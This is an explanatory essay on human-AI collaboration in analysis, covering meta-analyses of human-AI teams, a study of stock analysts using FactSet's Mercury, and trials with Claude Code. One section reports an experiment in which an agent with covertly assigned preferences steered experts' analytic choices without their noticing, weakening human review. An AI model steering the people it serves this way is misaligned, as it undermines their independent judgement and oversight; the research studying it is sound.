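Checking AI work can take as much skill as doing it. *Statistical Proof as a Window into Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) finds that a researcher has to quickly diagnose what is wrong with a proof before guiding the model to correct it. In this view, AI shifts expertise to other parts of the job but does not reduce the need for it.

Checking and redoing AI work can also take longer than doing the task without AI, as Patwardhan and colleagues calculated for GPT-4o on GDPval tasks. Confirming a draft's citations should be fairly quick, but finding what it omitted may mean repeating the search.

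Analysts can concentrate on the few claims that support the conclusion and leave checking links, quotations and sums to software. Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence, because both may have the same blind spots. That is a serious objection to asking a second model whether an argument is convincing, but a much weaker one to using software that searches the cited document for a quotation.

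A model's draft can also influence the judgement of the analyst who is meant to correct it. Edmondson, a US naval intelligence analyst, argues in *Judgment Under Tempo* that digital platforms in general pose a similar danger, because tools that reward speed and easily readable results can gradually make deep understanding harder to sustain, usually without causing immediate errors.

In the Norland example, reading the model's draft first might raise the number of shared errors from 3 to 10. The analyst could still get 80 questions right, but the best possible joint score would fall from 97 to 90. An agency that measured only the analyst's accuracy wouldn't notice the loss.

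The simplest remedy is for the analyst to record an answer before seeing the model's, as the clinicians did in the studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed. This loses some of the time the model saves, because the analyst has to read the evidence first. Before the model starts searching, the analyst could instead write down a provisional judgement, the main alternatives and the evidence that would change their mind, which would take less time. Neither version stops the analyst from deferring to the model afterwards. Campagner and colleagues use the term "dominance trap" for cases in which a model's large lead discourages people from correcting its remaining errors.

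Junior analysts may also lose the practice that would make them experts. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Missing Junior Loop." They argue that people learn to check work by first doing routine work, so a firm that automates the routine work eventually runs out of good checkers. This is an economic theory, and they did not measure any loss of skill. They suggest that AI could also provide simulated practice and help people reach mastery sooner.

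That reply is plausible for forecasting, because analysts seldom learn from routine work how accurate they are. A junior who worked through 50 old cases and learned the outcome of each would get more feedback than many veterans have had. Simulations may be less effective for teaching juniors to question a source or understand what a customer needs.

Finally, the best division of work changes with each new model. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows that a person and a model can do better together than either alone only while the model is strong enough to help the person but not yet strong enough to replace them. This range of model strength narrows as the model's information overlaps more with the person's.

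Agarwal and colleagues estimate that in fact-checking, a stronger model with web access leaves people a much smaller share of the work. With GPT-4o, the best rule for dividing the work sent 45.5% of statements to people and improved accuracy by 2.3 percentage points over the model alone. With GPT-5.6 Sol and web access, people would receive 13.9% of statements and add only 0.4 points. The participants were not professional fact-checkers, and experts might keep a larger share. But the researchers also checked 20 of Sol's apparent errors by hand and found that in 12 of them the official answer was wrong or ambiguous, so there may be even fewer real errors for people to correct.

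An organisation can treat any division of work as temporary and measure it again with each new model. With Agarwal and colleagues' method, this requires only the new model's estimates, because the organisation can reuse its earlier measurements of people's accuracy. The method assumes that people respond to a given estimate from the new model as they did to the same estimate from the old one. If people trust the new model more, the organisation would have to test them again too.

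## Do people working with models produce better analysis than either alone?

In experiments up to 2023, people working with an AI system usually did better than people working alone. On average, though, the team did worse than the better of the two on its own, so it failed the hardest test, called complementarity, which requires the team to beat both. The comparison with people working alone matters most to an agency whose rules require a person to sign every report, while an agency that already has a good model needs to know whether adding a person improves the model's work.

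### What experiments up to 2023 found

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. To put accuracy rates, errors and quality marks on one scale, they divided each difference between averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how much scores vary.

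The teams beat people working alone by 0.64 on this scale. If scores follow a bell curve, the average team did better than about 74% of people without AI. But the teams scored 0.23 lower than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, so giving that one the whole job would have produced better results on average.

Two tasks from one of the experiments show how this can happen. The AI was equally accurate at both, and the participants came from the same pool.

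| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Team against person | Team against AI | Team against the better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 | −4 | −4 |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 | +17 | +9 |

People judged the hotel reviews much better with the AI's help, but still worse than the AI did alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern across the whole collection. When people were better alone, the teams beat them by an average of 0.46, but when the AI was better alone, the teams fell short of it by an average of 0.54. In more than 95% of cases, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, and people who are good at a task may also be better at knowing when to trust the AI. This explanation is a hypothesis, but it is consistent with the fact that overruling a model hurts the result unless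 the person is right more often than wrong when doing so.

Part of the average shortfall may arise because the team is compared with whichever of the two, person or AI, scored higher alone. Even if they are equally good, one will score higher in any given experiment by luck, and the team has to beat that score. An organisation also has to choose between them before it knows which will do better.

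The type of task mattered too. On decisions, where participants chose from a fixed set of options, the teams scored 0.27 below the better of the person or the model alone. On creation tasks, such as writing a text, they scored 0.19 above it. Only 34 of the 370 results came from creation tasks, so that gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two types was statistically significant. Analysis involves both types, since judging whether Norland will close its border is a decision and writing the brief is a creation task. Working as a team could therefore improve the brief overall while making the judgement in it worse.

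Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that creation tasks go better because they include routine parts that the AI can fill in. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each did the whole task. Only three experiments assigned them separate parts in advance. The average result of those three was positive, but the plausible range ran from a substantial loss to a large gain. So in 2023, researchers had hardly tested dividing the work between a person and an AI, which is the central idea of a hybrid workflow.

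All these experiments used systems that are now old. Models have improved much faster than people since then, so more tasks probably now resemble the hotel-review task than the bird task. The fact-checking estimates by Agarwal and colleagues, in which people add less to a stronger model, are consistent with this.

### Richer reports, less accurate forecasts

The best evidence on working analysts comes from finance. On 14 December 2023, FactSet, which sells data to stock analysts, launched an AI tool called Mercury that answers questions in plain language, draws charts and assembles presentations from FactSet's databases. Every subscriber could use it at no extra cost. The launch created a natural experiment, in which an event that researchers didn't arrange changes one group's circumstances but not another's.

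In *Generative AI for Analysts*, Xue, Zhang and Zhu (2025) compared reports that cited FactSet as a data source with reports that didn't, before and after Mercury's launch. Their 2026 revision covers 39,176 reports on US companies by 413 analyst teams. Reports citing FactSet were already richer before the launch, so the researchers measured how much more those reports changed than the others. They also adjusted for the analyst, the date, and the company's circumstances that year, so that a switch to busier companies or better analysts wouldn't look like an effect of AI.

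A language model, GPT-4o-mini, counted the distinct sources, topics and methods in each report. The table gives the extra change in reports citing FactSet.

| Content of the report | Extra items after the launch | Increase on the earlier average |
|---|---|---|
| Sources cited in the text | 2.3 | 27% |
| Sources for figures | 1.0 | 29% |
| Sources for tables | 1.7 | 23% |
| Topics about the company | 2.9 | 24% |
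| Topics about the industry | 1.4 | 26% |
| Topics about the wider economy | 1.5 | 24% |
| Methods for analysing past results | 0.2 | 11% |
| Methods for valuing the company | 0.5 | 19% |
| Forecasting methods | 1.0 | 27% |

The reports also came out slightly faster. Across the sample, 29% appeared within three days of the company's earnings announcement. After the launch, the likelihood of appearing that quickly rose by 3.3 percentage points for reports citing FactSet.

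But their earnings forecasts became less accurate. To score each analyst's accuracy, Xue and colleagues took the typical error of analysts who had forecast the same company's earnings in the previous 90 days, subtracted the analyst's own error, and divided by the standard deviation of all the errors. A higher score means a more accurate forecast. If the typical error is 10 cents a share, the standard deviation is 20 cents, and an analyst misses by 4 cents, the score is (10 − 4) ÷ 20 = 0.30.

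After the launch, this score fell by 0.157 for reports citing FactSet, relative to the others. In the example, the analyst's forecast would miss by about 3 cents more. The average score in the sample was 0.435, probably because a new forecast can use more recent information than those of the past three months. The fall was more than a third of that average. The first version of the paper, from November 2025, reported a 59% rise in forecast errors, but it used a different sample and method, so that figure isn't directly comparable with the revised one.

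These reports drew on a wider range of sources and methods, so a customer who judged them by that range would have thought they were getting better. But unusual trading around the reports, a sign of how much new information investors see in them, fell by 21% of its average level.

Xue and colleagues looked for reasons why the AI-assisted reports contained more evidence but less accurate forecasts. To check for invented or irrelevant material, they tested whether the good and bad news in each report predicted the company's later earnings, and it did so equally well in reports written with and without AI. The AI-assisted reports were also no more repetitive and no harder to read. Accuracy fell no more in the ones that came out fastest, which counts against simple haste as the explanation.

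They think that the analysts had more information than they could weigh. The fall in accuracy was concentrated among analysts with little attention to spare:

| Condition | Change in accuracy under heavier demands | Change under lighter demands |
|---|---|---|
| Number of companies the analyst follows | −0.174 | +0.044 |
| Size of the analyst's team (smaller teams have less help) | −0.191 | −0.020 |
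| Forecasts for several companies on the same day | −0.205 | −0.066 |

All three differences are in the same direction, but only the one for the number of companies is statistically significant at the 5% level. None of the changes under lighter demands is distinguishable from zero.

Xue and colleagues also gave the good and bad news from the reports, together with company accounts and other analysts' forecasts, to a random forest, a statistical model that averages many decision trees. Its forecasts were no less accurate for the AI-assisted reports, so the information was still useful to a system that could process all of it. The random forest was also somewhat more accurate than the analysts overall, but this may be because its training data included years later than those of some forecasts it made.

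As part of their explanation, Xue and colleagues argue that the AI-assisted reports contained more conflicting signals, and that conflicting signals go with worse forecasts. Both are true in their data, but measured conflict increased very little, so it accounts for only about 0.004 (0.016 × 0.256) of the 0.157 fall. The volume of material may still have overloaded the analysts.

It is also not certain that AI caused the change. Xue and colleagues could see which analysts cited FactSet but not which ones used Mercury, and some of the other analysts may have used ChatGPT. Misclassifying analysts this way would usually make an effect look smaller than it is. A more serious problem is that analysts may have turned to FactSet when a forecast was unusually difficult. The same comparison for three rival data providers showed no such changes, so an industry-wide trend is unlikely to explain the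 result. The tool studied also dates from 2023 and was better at supplying evidence than at helping analysts weigh it.

### More projects, but no more papers

A randomised trial avoids the problem of analysts choosing their own tools. In March 2026, Anthropic recruited social scientists who had not yet adopted coding agents (AI systems that write and run programs) and gave 400 of them free access to its own agent, Claude Code, for two months. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports that over the next six months these researchers began 14% more empirical projects than a control group without the free access, but submitted or posted no more papers. Six months is a short time in social science, so some of those projects may still become papers.

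In the group with Claude Code, 39% used AI for robustness checks, compared with 28% of the control group. These checks repeat an analysis with different choices to see whether the result holds, and critics say AI analysis lacks this kind of testing. But the figures only measure the use of AI for these checks, and people may have used it for checks they would have done anyway. Many in the control group also used AI, so the trial compares more AI use with less, rather than people using AI with people working alone.

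Researchers who had adopted coding agents on their own initiative did produce more research than those who hadn't, and an LLM judge rated their work higher. But productive researchers may be quicker to try new tools, so without the randomised groups, this difference would not show that the agents helped.

### Who makes the judgement calls?

These studies measure what a team produces. A second Anthropic experiment examined who in the team made the decisions. *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) explains that when experts give work to an agent, people usually assume the experts still decide what to measure and how to interpret unclear evidence.

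To test this, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, asked 50 practitioners of causal analysis, which estimates what effect something had, to evaluate an advice programme for a fictional farming cooperative. They worked with Claude Code for about an hour and had to make five decisions, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, sets out:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
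|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Yield for the money spent on running the farm | Yield per hectare |
| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences in their levels | Compare their changes over time |
| Which farms to assess | All members | Only farms in the programme |
| How to weight them | By production | Equally |
| What to recommend | Discontinue the programme | Roll it out |

A competent analyst could defend either option in each row, but the choice can change the result. Suppose the programme raises yields by 10% on four small farms and lowers them by 5% on one large farm that produces as much as the other four together. The average gain is 7% if every farm counts equally, but 2.5% if farms are weighted by production. If the programme pays for itself only when yields rise by at least 5%, the first calculation supports it and the second doesn't. Both calculations are valid, since the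 first describes the typical member and the second the cooperative's total harvest.

For each participant and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. It had hidden instructions to argue honestly, not alter the data, and change its mind if the data clearly supported the other option. The participants didn't know its preferences were assigned.

On the first four decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, where chance would give 50%. A coin flip determined the agent's side, so the participants' own views can't explain this. The agent's preference had a much smaller direct effect on the fifth decision, the final recommendation. It shifted the share choosing an option by 17 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

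But by then, the earlier choices had largely settled the recommendation. In an unplanned analysis, the researchers could correctly predict 82% of the recommendations from the coin flips for the first four decisions alone. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time.

*Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), an article from KIberblick, a German site about AI, reports that in 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a position. In 39%, the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. When the agent disagreed with a participant's view, the participant switched sides 60% of the time.

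Afterwards, participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

The experiment doesn't show that the agent made anyone's analysis worse, because every group used it and the task had no right answer. The tests of cognitive surrender did have right answers, and people in them adopted a chatbot's mistakes. Accepting a sensible argument is also a reasonable way to choose between two good options, particularly in an unfamiliar field. The participants knew the methods but not farming, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience of this kind of analysis. A specialist with years of work on Norland would probably have stronger views and give them up less easily.

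In normal use, an agent has preferences even though nobody assigns them. KIberblick reports that without an assigned side, the agent picked the same five options in 91% of runs. If many analysts use the same agent, their work could become more uniform for no good reason. When 29 teams analysed the same football data, readers could at least see how much the answer depended on each team's choices. If the teams had all used one agent, they might have agreed, and a reader could have mistaken that agreement for confirmation.

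### What the experiment means for human review

Organisations often treat a person's approval as the safeguard on AI work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that having an overseer doesn't make oversight reliable. They write that guidelines tell users to audit claims and double-check for mistakes, but current systems give users almost no means of doing so.

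Better tools for finding mistakes would not have helped in the farming experiment, because each choice was defensible. A reviewer could have checked every calculation and still found nothing wrong with the choices. An analyst who signed the report would be accepting responsibility for it without necessarily having added a second, independent judgement.

The proposal from inside the US intelligence community recommends asking analysts to disclose what AI contributed, but this has a similar weakness. Analysts can disclose only influence they notice and think worth mentioning, and few of these participants mentioned any. A session log would be more informative because it would record who first proposed each choice and whether anyone discussed the alternative.

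Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could make the best case for every option, or ask for the analyst's view before giving their own. Both ideas are sensible, but the experiment tested neither. Since 60% switched sides, forming a view first seems to give only partial protection, although a view written down with reasons might be harder to abandon than one mentioned in passing.

Before signing an analysis, Turner would want to be able to explain why its choices fit the question and how the conclusions might change under the alternatives, wherever the ideas came from. An agent makes it easier to check the alternatives. Four decisions with two options each give 16 combinations, and an agent could run all of them. Reporting that "11 of the 16 versions support the programme" would show readers how much the conclusion depends on the analyst's choices, even if the agent suggested every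 one of them. Running these combinations wouldn't help with a choice that neither the analyst nor the agent had noticed, such as which harvests to include.

### Where teams beat both

Some combinations of people and models outperform either alone. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses that people and AI systems made from over 2,100 realistic written cases. Combined human and AI diagnoses were significantly more accurate than those from medical professionals or AI systems alone. Adding one AI model to a group of people improved the group's diagnoses, as did adding people to a group of models. Groups with several of each did best.

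The researchers attribute the gain to people and models making different kinds of errors. Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time and take a majority vote on a yes-or-no question. The majority is right 89.6% of the time if their errors are unrelated, but only 80% of the time if they all make the same errors. Voting also means that no one person has to decide whom to trust. The people judging hotel reviews lost accuracy when they made that decision.

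Intelligence agencies could pool probabilities in much the same way. An analyst and several models could each estimate the chance that Norland will close its border, without seeing the others' estimates, and the agency could take the median. Reasons are harder to pool. If one forecaster expects a closure because the depots are full and another because of a disease outbreak, the agency can't average the two explanations into something useful to the customer. The medical cases were also easier to work with than most intelligence questions because the relevant facts were already provided.

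If one person has to decide when to trust the model, feedback on whether their answers were right may help. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses all 74 papers behind the results of Vaccaro and colleagues. Most of the experiments never gave participants this feedback, but teams tended to do better in those that did. Explanations from the AI were associated with teams beating the better of the person and the model alone when people also received feedback, and with teams falling short of it when they didn't. This fits the idea that an explanation is useful only to someone who has learned when to believe it. The evidence is tentative because the experiments differed in many other ways, and trials that vary only the feedback would be a better test. Most analysts would lack such feedback, since their employers seldom track how their forecasts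 turn out.

The amount of work a tool creates also matters. Xue and colleagues contrast their result with a study of Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT, which reduced Italian analysts' ability to process information. Stock analysts therefore seem to have done worse both when they lost ChatGPT and when they gained Mercury. Xue and colleagues think this is because ChatGPT mainly took over routine tasks and freed the analysts' attention, whereas Mercury gave them more material to check and weigh. Analysts who followed fewer companies had no measurable loss of accuracy with Mercury. An employer that responds to a faster tool by giving each analyst more companies to follow would recreate the conditions in which forecasts got worse.
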